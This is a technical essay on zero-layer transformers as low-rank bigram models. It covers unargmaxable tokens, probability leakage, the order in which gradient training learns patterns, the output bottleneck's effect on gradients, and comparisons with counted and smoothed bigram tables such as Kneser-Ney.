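Tokens that can never have the highest logit are rare at the widths of modern models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for them. For each token, the test first runs a quick search for a vector that gives the token the highest logit. If the search fails, linear programming determines whether such a vector exists. They found no affected tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, and some in 13 of 143 translation models. The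 affected tokens were infrequent and mostly meaningless character fragments. Only two were recognizable word stems, one of them "erecti", which came from unusual ways of splitting words. With random unembeddings and 10,000 tokens, they expect the problem to disappear above a width of about 30. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more transformer language models and found no affected tokens.

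In a zero-layer transformer, any token that passes this test can rank first after some current token, because the current token's embedding can be any vector. But the model may still predict a row of bigram probabilities badly. With four tokens and a width of 2, for example, it can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings, even when every token can rank first.

### Near-impossible successors

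Most tokens hardly ever follow a given token, and a narrow model can't give each of them its own very low logit. Any probability they receive comes from the plausible successors. If 45,000 near-impossible tokens each get a probability of one in a million, together they take 4.5% of the probability and add about 0.046 nats to the loss for that row. Training lowers the loss by reducing their combined probability, but each token contributes almost nothing to it.

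A model can leak a lot of probability to impossible successors only if it substantially underestimates at least one real successor. Finlayson and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for individual tokens. If a model always gives each real successor at least 90% of its true probability, the real successors together receive at least 90% of the total, which leaves at most 10% for all the impossible ones combined.

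The condition on average unembeddings shows where the leaks can occur. In the width-1 model, "cat" and "dog" have the same unembedding. If the model's unembeddings stayed fixed, but "cat" followed "the" with probability 0.8 and "dog" never did, the prediction after "the" would not change, and "dog" would still get 0.4. Finlayson and colleagues use this condition to test suspicious tokens. They look for a probability distribution that gives a token zero probability but has the same average unembedding as the model's prediction. If none exists and the model has minimized its loss, the token must be a real successor.

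Finlayson and colleagues used the test to decide which tokens GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, should be allowed to generate. After "Taylor", for example, the model gave some implausible tokens higher probabilities than many plausible ones. A simple probability cutoff can't remove those implausible tokens without also removing the plausible ones ranked below them. Their method removed some of the implausible tokens and kept many of the plausible ones. In pilot studies, it improved generated text when they restricted the model to fairly likely tokens. These results are indirect evidence that narrow output matrices cause some of the leakage, though Finlayson and colleagues think it probably has many other causes. The assumption behind their test suits a zero-layer transformer better than GPT-2, because training can freely adjust the zero-layer model's embedding for each current token.

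### Frequent tokens with many plausible successors

Izzo found that Pythia models often predict badly even on contexts they have seen thousands of times if many continuations are plausible. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times in the training corpus, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counted distribution and the largest model's distance from it was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. One of these contexts, the letters "ISI" followed by two line breaks, occurs 33,697 times. The model's total variation distance from the counts was 0.76, and its prediction was more spread out than the counts.

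Sampling noise can't explain a gap that large. The counted distribution has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over about 300 tokens, and estimating that uniform distribution from 33,697 occurrences would produce a distance of only about 0.04 by chance.

Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, the fit was better for longer ones, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. This trend may not carry over to bigrams in a zero-layer transformer, because one-token contexts make up its entire loss. A full transformer meets them only at the start of a text, so they contribute little to its loss. Width alone doesn't explain Izzo's result, since his free matrices of width 2,560 fitted the same sample much better than the trained models did.

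His "frequent" contexts are also rare compared with common tokens. For example, a context that occurs 33,697 times accounts for about one in nine million of a Pythia model's training predictions. The most common tokens in a bigram table affect the loss far more, and a zero-layer transformer can give a few of them perfect rows. It can reserve a coordinate that is 1 in the embedding of "the" and 0 in all other embeddings. The corresponding coordinates of the unembeddings can then correct every logit after "the" without changing any other row. A model of width 768 could do this for 768 tokens, which would make up about 60% of a text if token frequencies followed Zipf's law. Sharing coordinates between similar tokens usually works better, but the option of reserving them limits how badly the model fits the most common rows. The worst-fitted broad rows probably belong to less common tokens whose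 successors differ from those of other tokens.

Within a broad row, the hardest differences to preserve may be those between successors that can usually replace each other. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. The quadratic approximation to the excess loss shows why such pairs matter. For one current token, Xu's version of it is equivalent to

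KL ≈ ½ Σ_{j<k} p(j|i) p(k|i) (δ_ji − δ_ki)²

where the sum runs over pairs of possible successors and δ is the error in each logit. An error in the difference between two logits is costly only if both successors are likely.

Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by changing the final vector before the unembedding. He compared random changes with equally long changes along the weakest 5% of the unembedding's singular directions, along which the vocabulary as a whole varies least. The changes along the weak directions moved the logits less, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. The weak directions also accounted for several times their expected 5% share of the difference between the unembeddings of the two most likely tokens.

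In the four-token language, only the weaker pattern distinguishes "cat" from "dog", and the width-1 model loses that pattern. A compression method that keeps the strongest patterns will drop such distinctions first. In all ten models Xu tested, removing the weakest 5, 10 or 20% of the unembedding's directions raised the loss more than removing random ones. When Xu instead ranked the directions by their estimated effect on the predictions, removing the lowest-ranked 10 or 20% raised the loss less than random removal in every model.

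## How does gradient training find the table, and in what order?

Training starts from two matrices of small random numbers, which give every token almost the same probability. Each step then improves the table a little. The order in which training fits the entries depends on how often each token occurs and on the logits being a product of two matrices. To separate these effects, we can start with a model in which every entry of the table is its own parameter.

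### Zipf's law and the speed of each row

The gradient on each logit contains the factor π_i, so the rows of common tokens change faster than those of rare ones. Under an exact Zipf's law, with frequency proportional to 1/rank, the most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary would fill 8.8% of all positions and the least common about one in 570,000. The top 100 tokens would make up 45% of the text, the top 1,000 66%, and the top 10,000 86%. Rare tokens still matter as a group, since those outside the top 10,000 would make up the remaining 14%.

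Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how much this slows training. Their model is a full V by V table, so it has no width limit. It also has no softmax. It uses row i directly as its prediction after token i, and training minimizes the squared difference from the token that actually came next. If all entries start at zero and the learning rate is η, the gap between an entry and the true p(j|i) after t steps is

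p(j|i) (1 − η π_i)^t

Kunstner and Bach set the step size η to 1/π_1, where π_1 is the frequency of the most common token. Under Zipf's law, the gap in the r-th row is then multiplied by 1 − 1/r at each step. The first step closes the whole gap in the first row but only 0.1% of the gap in the thousandth.

After t steps, the rows of roughly the 2t most common tokens are close to their targets, and the rest have hardly moved. (The 2 comes from squaring the gap.) Kunstner and Bach also assume that the successors within each row follow Zipf's law when sorted by probability, which gives every row the same squared error at the start. The remaining error is then the share of the text made up of tokens outside the top 2t, or about 1 − ln(2t)/ln V. Setting this equal to ε gives

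t ≈ ½ V^(1−ε)

A rough model therefore takes few steps to train, but the number of steps needed for an accurate one grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary. The remaining error has the same form as Enoch and Dohmatob's law for narrow models with random embeddings. Training the full table for t steps leaves about the same relative error as limiting their model to a width of 2t.

Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Kunstner and Bach use sign descent as a simpler stand-in. It moves every entry by the same fixed amount at each step and uses only the sign of the gradient, so rare rows move as fast as common ones. The drawback is that an entry never settles. Once it reaches its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across it, with an average error of about half a step. A row has V such entries,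 so the steps must get smaller as the vocabulary grows, and the number of steps needed is proportional to √V. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the two formulas give roughly these numbers:

| Remaining error | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1,700 steps | 150 steps |
| 10% | 8,500 steps | 260 steps |
| 5% | 15,000 steps | 380 steps |

Sign descent scales better than gradient descent only when ε is below one half. Its advantage also depends on Zipf's law. If token frequencies fell as 1/r², a few tokens would make up most of the text, and the number of steps gradient descent needs would not grow with the vocabulary.

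Kunstner and Bach checked the formulas on OpenWebText with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Both methods came close to the predicted curves but didn't match them exactly, because the formulas hold only in the limit of a very large vocabulary. The calculation also assumes that each step uses the entire dataset. They say it isn't obvious how to extend the calculation to cross-entropy or to a product of two matrices.

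Cross-entropy probably makes rare entries even slower. For small errors δ_ji in the logits, linearizing the gradient π_i (q(j|i) − p(j|i)) gives

dδ_ji/dt ≈ −p(i, j) (δ_ji − δ̄_i)

where δ̄_i is the average error in the row. With square loss, all the entries in a row approach their targets at the same rate, π_i. With cross-entropy, the rate near the optimum is the frequency of the pair, so a rare successor of a common token also takes a long time. Ziming Liu found a similar dependence on vocabulary size in an embedding and an unembedding trained with cross-entropy on independent tokens. The excess loss fell as a power of the number of steps, and the fall was slower for larger vocabularies.

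### The first steps

At the start of training, q(j|i) is about 1/V for every pair. The gradient barely changes over the first few steps, so their effects simply add up. If each logit is a separate parameter, its value after s steps is about

s η π_i (p(j|i) − 1/V)

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the output matrix of a transformer with attention layers but no MLPs. Each token in the model has its own coordinate instead of a short embedding, so there is again no width limit. The square root of the formula's summed squared errors is at most 3(sη)², so the formula is accurate while sη is small.

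These early logits are linear in the probabilities, whereas the final ones are linear in their logarithms. After "the" in the four-token language, the early logits of "cat", "dog" and each article are in the ratio 5 to 1 to −3. At the optimum they are 0.932, 0.422 and −0.677. The factor π_i also makes the early rows larger for common tokens, but a fully trained table has no such scaling.

Im and colleagues tested the formula on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted output matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for a uniform guess, to 5.35. In the predicted matrix, words with high scores after "red"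 included "ball", "car" and "balloon". The output matrix kept much of its bigram content even though the attention layers, which were training at the same time, let the model use earlier words.

In a zero-layer transformer, the first update reaches the logits only through the starting vectors. Updating the embedding of i changes the logit of token k by

η π_i Σ_j (p(j|i) − q(j|i)) (u_k·u_j)

If the unembeddings have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other, this is roughly the previous formula plus some interference. If the unembeddings start out very short, all the dot products are tiny, so the table hardly changes at first.

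### Strong patterns before weak ones

A short start also changes the order of learning. Suppose that one pattern in the logit table has strength a in W_E and strength b in W_U, so its strength in the product is s = ab. Let g be the strength of the same pattern in the remaining error, π_i (p(j|i) − q(j|i)). The chain rule multiplies the gradient on each matrix by the other matrix, so

da/dt = g b and db/dt = g a

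where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If a and b are equal, these combine into

ds/dt = 2 g s

Each pattern grows in proportion to its current strength, like money earning compound interest, and g sets the interest rate. Small differences in g produce large differences in s while the patterns are still weak. (If both matrices started at exactly zero, nothing would ever grow, which is one reason to start from random numbers.)

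For the four-token language, the initial error is each probability minus 0.25, multiplied by the token frequency, which is also 0.25. This error contains a pattern of strength 0.15 that separates articles from nouns and a pattern of strength 0.05 that records which noun an article favours. The following table shows roughly how many steps each pattern takes to reach half its final strength at a learning rate of 0.1. It compares a width-2 model, in which both patterns start at a strength of 0.001, with a full table of separate logits that starts at zero.

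| Pattern | Product of two matrices | Separate logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles or nouns | 270 steps | 140 steps |
| Which noun an article favours | 630 steps | 60 steps |

With separate logits, both patterns start growing at once, and the weaker one reaches its halfway point first because its final strength is lower. In the product, the stronger pattern grows three times as fast as the weaker one from its tiny start. After 400 steps, the stronger pattern is nearly complete, while the weaker one has reached only about a tenth of its final strength. At that point, the width-2 model predicts much like the best width-1 model and gives "the" and "a" almost the same row.

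Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, state a general version of this result, based on earlier work on linear networks by Saxe and others. They consider two matrices trained with square loss to reproduce a target table. If the matrices start very small and aligned with the target's singular patterns, a pattern with singular value σ stays close to zero until a time proportional to 1/σ, then rises abruptly to its final strength. In their experiments, small random starting matrices behaved similarly. They use square loss because cross-entropy makes the patterns interact, though the two patterns in the four-token language hardly do.

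The growth rule doesn't depend on square loss. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) derives it for a softmax model, assuming the two factors start balanced. It also finds that the size of the largest class limits how fast the singular values can grow at the start.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order in a two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that hunts in groups is", followed by an animal or a plant. By the 20th pass through the data, the model had separated animals from plants. It learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes. Full language models may also learn broad categories early. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that word categories such as animals become detectable in the unembeddings of Pythia models about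 1% of the way through training.

### What comes first in real text

In real text, the strongest pattern initially should be overall token frequency, because nearly every row shares it. If tokens were independent and followed Zipf's law exactly, the initial error would be a single pattern with a strength of about 0.013 for GPT-2's vocabulary. An isolated pair such as "Barack" and "Obama", which might make up one in 100,000 neighbouring pairs, has a strength of about 0.00001. Under plain gradient descent from a small start, the pair would take more than a thousand times as long to emerge. Groups of similar tokens fall in between, because all their members contribute to the same pattern. Adam should narrow these gaps considerably by enlarging the updates of rare tokens, but Kunstner and Bach's calculation covers only the full table.

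A model that has learned little besides token frequencies may stay in that state for a while, because every other pattern is still weak and so grows slowly. Ziming Liu hypothesizes that this explains why, when large models start training at a high learning rate without warmup, the loss falls quickly to about 7.5 and then more slowly. That is close to 7.57, the loss of a model that uses only Zipf-distributed token frequencies. In his small models trained on token frequencies alone, a higher learning rate reduced the embeddings' effective dimension, which fits the idea that large early steps favour the frequency pattern.

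If there are more patterns than dimensions, the simplest expectation is that a model learns them from strongest to weakest until it runs out of dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings*, derive this behaviour for models similar to word2vec, which add one independent direction at a time until they reach full capacity. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same in a preliminary test with square loss, where a narrow model's singular values approached the d largest ones of the target. With cross-entropy, the best table of rank d isn't a truncated SVD, so the model may not end up with exactly the d strongest patterns.

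Training can also get stuck before it finds a table that the width allows. In *Bigram 2*, Ziming Liu returned to the left-or-right walk around a circle of 10 points, where width 4 is enough to reach the best possible perplexity of 2. Six of 12 random starts reached it, and the other six stopped at 2.10 to 2.13, about 0.05 to 0.06 nats above the best possible loss.

Liu's model used tied embeddings with a trainable matrix A between them, so the logit of j after i was e_j·(A e_i). In all the unsuccessful runs A had one negative eigenvalue, and in all the successful ones it had two or three. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, a token gives higher logits to tokens with the opposite sign, which keeps it from predicting itself. A zero-layer transformer with separate embedding and unembedding matrices is less constrained, and Liu's untied models did find the exact fit for a 10-token language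 at width 3. It is unknown whether they would always do so for larger tables.

### Late training

Once a sufficiently wide model has learned the proportions among observed successors, training mainly lowers the logits of pairs that never occur. The resulting difference between observed and unobserved pairs comes to dominate the logit table, as Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis approximate this difference with a table that has a 1 for each pair in the training text and a 0 for every other pair, with each row's average subtracted. The entries in this table don't depend on how often a pair occurs, whereas early in training frequency determines each pair's weight.

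Zhao and colleagues compared this approximation with a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories from TinyStories. Contexts with identical sets of successors had closely aligned vectors, while the vectors of contexts with no successors in common had low similarity.

Models trained on large corpora may never get this far. The gradient on an unseen pair's logit shrinks with the pair's predicted probability, so if each logit is a separate parameter, the logit falls only as the logarithm of training time.

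A narrow model can't always separate a token's observed successors from all others, so the probabilities of unobserved successors may stop falling. Suppose that in a language with the same four tokens, "the" is followed by "the" with probability 0.1, "cat" with 0.5 and "dog" with 0.4, but never by "a". A width-1 model whose unembeddings are −1 for articles and 1 for nouns can't lower the probability of "a" without also lowering that of "the". For these unembeddings, the best embedding of "the" is 1.10, and "a" keeps a probability of 0.05 however long training continues. The embedding would grow without limit only if neither article ever followed "the". Finite optima of this kind are probably common for real tokens with thousands of successors, and the pattern of which pairs occur need not dominate.

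### What passes back through the output matrix

A narrow output matrix may also slow learning down. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi compare the change that a training step makes to the logits with the logit gradient, which is the direction that would lower the loss fastest if the logits were free. If a step changes the two matrices by ΔW_U and ΔW_E, the logit table changes by

ΔW_U (W_E + ΔW_E) + W_U ΔW_E

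Each of the two products has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d. At width 768, the limit is 1,536, while the logit gradient can have a rank close to the vocabulary size. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, fewer than 1,000 singular patterns captured about 70% of the gradient, but capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000.

The bound on rank doesn't restrict a zero-layer transformer more than its width already does. Two tables of rank d differ by a matrix of rank at most 2d, so a change of higher rank would produce a table the model can't represent.

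The second part of Godey and Artzi's argument concerns the gradient that reaches the vectors below the output matrix, which in a zero-layer transformer are the embeddings. The matrix reduces the logit gradient from V numbers, one for each logit, to d numbers, and any part of the gradient at right angles to all the matrix's columns is lost. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the lost part had 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm, and the cosine similarity between the surviving part and the full gradient was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. These measure the same thing, since by Pythagoras's theorem losing 95% of the norm leaves a cosine of 0.31, and losing 99% leaves 0.14.

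The share of the gradient lost is close to what a random direction would lose. When a random direction in 50,257 dimensions is projected onto 768 of them, the part removed has 99.2% of the original norm. Godey and Artzi note that a projection aimed at the strongest patterns could keep much more of the gradient. However, losing most of the gradient doesn't by itself mean that training is going badly. Part of what is lost may come from errors that no change to the vector could fix, like the width-1 model's errors on "cat" and "dog" after "the". Another part is noise from seeing one sampled token at a time.

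Godey and Artzi's two-billion-parameter models give more direct evidence that the bottleneck slows training. The model with an output matrix of rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion, about a sixteenth as many. Part of this gap must come from the limits on what a rank-32 matrix can express, which raise its minimum loss. These models also have six layers below the output matrix, all of which learn from the compressed gradient, whereas a zero-layer transformer has none. The gradient reaches its embeddings through W_U and its unembeddings through W_E.

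### A language that only repeats

Godey and Artzi also attribute their width-576 transformer's failures on SpamLang, the language of repeated symbols, to the compressed gradient. Too few useful updates per symbol could also be the cause. Whatever the vocabulary size, each model trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 128 texts, or 640,000 texts in total, each 64 symbols long. Each symbol was the subject of about 39 texts with a vocabulary of 16,384, which the model learned, but only about five with 131,072, where training failed. Its roughly 300 occurrences were all in those five texts, so the model had about five training steps in which to learn from it. As the vocabulary grew, the gradient became more compressed and each symbol received fewer useful updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

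SpamLang is a bigram language, so a zero-layer transformer could train on the same data, and for this model we can check whether compression alone prevents learning. Suppose the 131,072 unembeddings are fixed random vectors of length 1 in 576 dimensions. The first time symbol i appears, gradient descent moves its embedding in the direction

u_i − Σ_j q(j|i) u_j

The sum is almost zero because it averages over all the symbols, so the embedding moves almost exactly in the correct direction, towards u_i. If the step makes the embedding about 17 units long, the model predicts i after i with a probability of about 99%. A single step is enough to learn the symbol, even though the output matrix removes about 99.8% of the norm of this gradient.

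That step would require an unusually high learning rate, in the thousands, because each text contributes only 1/128 of the average gradient in its batch. Godey and Artzi trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which limits how far each parameter moves per step, however large its gradient is. With the same optimizer and only five texts per symbol, a zero-layer transformer might well fail too, but mainly because its embeddings wouldn't have time to grow. It would also have to learn every symbol separately, whereas a deep transformer could in principle use its shared layers to learn one rule for copying any symbol.

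## How does it compare with a bigram model built by counting?

Counting produces the bigram table in one pass through the text, without gradients or learning rates. Write c(i, j) for the number of times that token j follows token i in the training text, and c(i) for the number of times that i occurs with any successor. The count model predicts

q(j|i) = c(i, j) / c(i)

A bigram model built by counting uses the training frequencies p(j|i) as its predictions, so its training loss equals the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one. This is the lowest training loss any model can reach when it sees only the current token, and a narrow zero-layer transformer usually can't reach it.

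The count model can have an infinite loss on new text. Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. If the training text contains "burnish" but never "burnish the", the model gives "the" a probability of zero after "burnish". If the pair then appears in new text, its loss is −ln 0, which is infinite, and this makes the average loss over the whole text infinite. A zero-layer transformer always has a finite loss because softmax never outputs zero.

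### How the error shrinks with more text

Even when every possible pair has occurred, the counted frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance. Barkeshli and colleagues calculate the cost. Take one row with K possible successors, and suppose that its token occurs n times. The counted frequency of successor j is right on average and has a variance of p_j(1 − p_j)/n. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by p_j, so its expected value is

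½ Σ_j (1 − p_j)/n = (K − 1)/(2n)

In a text of N tokens, token i occurs about π_i N times, so the expected divergence of its row is (K_i − 1)/(2π_i N). The loss multiplies this by π_i, and the frequency cancels. Rare rows are less accurate, but they matter less to exactly the same degree. Summing over the vocabulary gives

excess loss ≈ (number of possible pairs − V) / (2N)

The counting model's excess loss therefore halves when the text doubles in length. In the language of "the", "a", "cat" and "dog", all 16 pairs are possible, so the excess is about 6/N nats after N tokens, or 0.006 nats after 1,000.

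Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on text generated from a counted bigram table, and these models improved more slowly. Their excess loss fell as N to the power −0.55 on average, so halving it took about 3.5 times as much text. Each model passed through its data only once, and the researchers suggest that several passes might extract more from the same text. The exponent also depends on the table. On random walks over a graph with 50,000 nodes and two million edges, the loss fell faster than 1/N.

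The 1/N formula underestimates the loss on real text. It assumes some smoothing to avoid infinite losses, and it omits a term that contains 1/p_j for every possible successor. That term is large as long as many possible pairs are too rare to have occurred.

### Smoothing

Smoothing moves some probability from the pairs in the training text to the pairs missing from it. The simplest method, add-one smoothing, pretends that every pair occurred once more than it did:

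q(j|i) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (c(i) + V)

Add-one smoothing distorts the table badly when the vocabulary is large. Suppose a token occurs 1,000 times in a text tokenized with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and one successor follows it 500 times. Smoothing lowers that successor's probability from 0.5 to 501/51,257, or about 0.01, because the added counts make up 98% of the row. Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods on up to ten million sentences and found that adding a constant to the counts performs poorly, even when they tuned the constant. Adding a constant also makes "burnish thou" as likely as "burnish the" if neither pair has occurred.

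Interpolation fixes the second problem by mixing the counts with the unigram distribution:

q(j|i) = λ c(i, j)/c(i) + (1 − λ) π_j

"The" is much more common than "thou", so it now gets a higher probability after "burnish". The weight λ has to be chosen using text left out of the counts, because on the training text the best value is always 1, which is plain counting. λ can also differ between rows. Chen and Goodman got better results when they based λ on the average count per distinct successor instead of the row's total count. A word seen ten times with ten different successors is a weaker basis for prediction than a word seen ten times with the same successor.

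Kneser–Ney smoothing subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every observed pair and redistributes what it has removed:

q(j|i) = max(c(i, j) − D, 0)/c(i) + [D s(i)/c(i)] × m_j/M

Here s(i) is the number of distinct successors of i, m_j is the number of distinct tokens that j follows, and M is the number of distinct pairs in the text. The last factor replaces the unigram distribution. "Obama" may be common in a news corpus, but if it follows few tokens other than "Barack", it is unlikely to follow a token that it has never followed before.

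The choice of m_j also makes the model's average prediction for each token equal the token's overall frequency. Over the whole text, the discount subtracts D from token j once for each distinct token that j follows, or D m_j in total. The second term redistributes D M in total and gives j a fraction m_j/M of it, which is also D m_j. A fully trained zero-layer transformer's average predictions also match the overall frequencies if one coordinate equals 1 in every embedding.

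Parikh, Dyer and colleagues (2013), in *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles*, illustrate the effect of distinct neighbours with counts for three words, here called A, B and C:

| Current word | next: A | next: B | next: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C occurs only once as the current word, and A follows it. With λ and D both set to 0.5, interpolation and Kneser–Ney each take half of the probability after C from this one observation and differ only in how they spread the other half:

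| Method | A after C | B after C | C after C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interpolation | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

B is the most common next word, with five of the 11 pairs, but it follows only itself. Interpolation makes B 2.5 times as likely as C, while Kneser–Ney makes them equally likely. According to *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, which summarizes later comparisons, an interpolated form of Kneser–Ney or a minor variation on it outperforms all the other smoothing techniques.

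### Storing pairs or vectors

A full table for GPT-2's vocabulary has 2.53 billion cells, but a count model only has to store the nonzero ones. Barkeshli and colleagues found about 130 million distinct pairs in 10 billion tokens of educational web text, or about 5% of the cells. If each pair takes two bytes for the second token's ID and four for the count, the table takes up about 780 megabytes. The 77 million parameters of a zero-layer transformer of width 768 take up about 310 megabytes at four bytes each.

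Most of the pairs are rare. To keep their experiments manageable, Barkeshli and colleagues removed every pair that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million. The 97 million pairs they removed make up at most 5% of the text. At six bytes per pair, the reduced table needs about 200 megabytes, less than the transformer. Storage alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer the low-rank model, at least at this width. However, the count table grows as the text gets longer, while the two matrices stay the same size.

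Reading a probability from the count table also takes less computation. The zero-layer transformer has to compute 50,257 dot products to normalize a row, unless it stores the normalizing constant for each current token.

### How a low-rank table fills the gaps

The count model estimates every row separately, so 10,000 occurrences of "cat" don't improve its predictions after "dog". In a zero-layer transformer, all the rows share the unembeddings, and tokens with similar roles get similar vectors. Pairs that occurred in training can therefore raise the probability of a related pair that never did.

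Suppose the width-1 model of the four-token language, trained on a long text, has learned an unembedding of −1 for both articles and 1 for both nouns. In this text "dog" occurs only five times, followed by "a" three times and by "cat" and "dog" once each. Because the two articles have the same unembedding, the model can match only their total probability after "dog", 0.6, and gives each article 0.3.

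| Model | the after dog | a after dog | cat after dog | dog after dog | KL divergence from the truth (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True row | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Counting | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | infinite |
| Add-one | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Width 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The low-rank model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 after "dog", although "the" never follows "dog" in the text, because it averages over "the" and "a", which behave alike elsewhere. The same averaging makes the predictions after "the" and "a" less accurate by erasing a real difference, since a low-rank model has no way to separate real differences from noise in advance.

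The class models of Saul and Pereira show this kind of sharing on real text. In their 32-class model, "twenty", "thirty" and the other multiples of ten up to "ninety" had the same most probable class, and "can", "could", "may", "should", "will" and "would" shared another. The model can predict "seventy three" from "sixty three" and "eighty three" even if "seventy three" never appears in the training text. It gave every word pair in the test text a positive probability without added smoothing.

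Saul and Pereira also used the class models, instead of the unigram distribution, to smooth a count model. Each row of the combined model mixes its own counts with the class model's prediction, in a proportion chosen on separate text. On pairs absent from the training text, perplexity was about 293,000 with one class, which is the unigram distribution, and about 151,000 with 32 classes, a gain of 0.66 nats per pair. Both figures are worse than a uniform guess over the 60,000 words, because each row gives most of its probability to pairs that occur in the training text. Perplexity on the whole test text fell only from 167.1 to 161.7, a gain of 0.03 nats per pair, because few of its pairs are absent from the training text.

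### Little text and much text

A low-rank model has fewer numbers to estimate, so chance affects it less. By an extension of the argument for counting, a model with k free numbers has a sampling error of roughly k/(2N). Leaving aside the constants that softmax ignores, a table of logits with rank d has d(2V − 1 − d) free numbers. That gives 6 for the four-token language at width 1 and 10 at width 2, compared with 12 for counting. The width-1 model also has a permanent excess loss of 0.013 nats, because it can't represent the true table. Adding the two kinds of error gives these approximate totals, in nats:

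| Tokens of training text | Counting | Width 1 | Width 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |

The width-1 model beats counting only for texts of up to about 240 tokens. Beyond that, counting keeps improving, but the width-1 model hardly improves. The width-2 model stays slightly ahead of counting at every length because the language has rank 2.

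Natural language probably has no such small exact rank, so counting should do better once there is enough text. At width 768, a zero-layer transformer with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 77 million free parameters, while the counted table has 130 million pairs. With 10 billion tokens, the formula gives a sampling error of about 0.004 nats for the transformer and 0.0065 nats for the table, a difference of less than 0.003 nats. The detail lost by the narrow model would add far more error if it follows the trend in Saul and Pereira's class models, which extrapolates to an excess of about 0.35 nats at 768 classes. Even if that extrapolation were ten times too high, counting would still do better. The formula understates the sampling error of counting because it omits possible pairs that haven't occurred yet, but smoothing deals with much of that error.

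Counting may do better even with much less text. On Saul and Pereira's 78 million words, counts smoothed with unigrams had a test perplexity of 167.1, compared with 283.2 for the 32-class model on its own. A wider low-rank model would narrow the gap, so this result doesn't show how much text is needed for one to overtake the other.

The comparison depends on the amount of text relative to the number of possible pairs. Parikh and colleagues added low-rank tables to Kneser–Ney smoothing. For bigrams, this gave only a small improvement on 14 million words of English with a vocabulary of 18,000. The improvement was larger on 3.5 million words of Russian with a vocabulary of 77,000, where the pair counts were much sparser.

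### Older low-rank language models

Saul and Pereira saw their 1997 class models as a counterpart of the SVD that minimizes KL divergence, with the drawback that training may reach only a local optimum.

The log-bilinear model, which Mnih and Hinton introduced in 2007, is closer to a zero-layer transformer. It multiplies the vector of each preceding word by a matrix that depends on the word's position, adds up the results, and takes the dot product of the sum with the vector of every possible next word. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model uses only one preceding word, its logits have the form u_j·e_i plus a bias for each next word, so it is effectively a zero-layer transformer. Mnih and Hinton used longer contexts, reaching a perplexity of 117.0 with five preceding words and 107.8 with ten on 14 million words of Associated Press news.

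Parikh and colleagues reached 108.4 on the same text with only three preceding words. They used rank to define a model between the unigram and the bigram, which they call a "1.5-gram". They find the best rank-κ approximation of the table of pair counts, measured by a version of KL divergence that also works for counts. At full rank, the approximation is the count table itself, which gives the bigram model. At rank one, every row has the same proportions, and these are the unigram frequencies because the best fit under this measure preserves the column totals. An SVD doesn't preserve those totals, so its rank-one approximation generally gives different proportions.

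The rank here is the rank of the count table, whereas the width of a zero-layer transformer limits the rank of the logits. A rank-one count table gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the current word is, but a width-1 zero-layer transformer can use the current word, as the four-token example shows.

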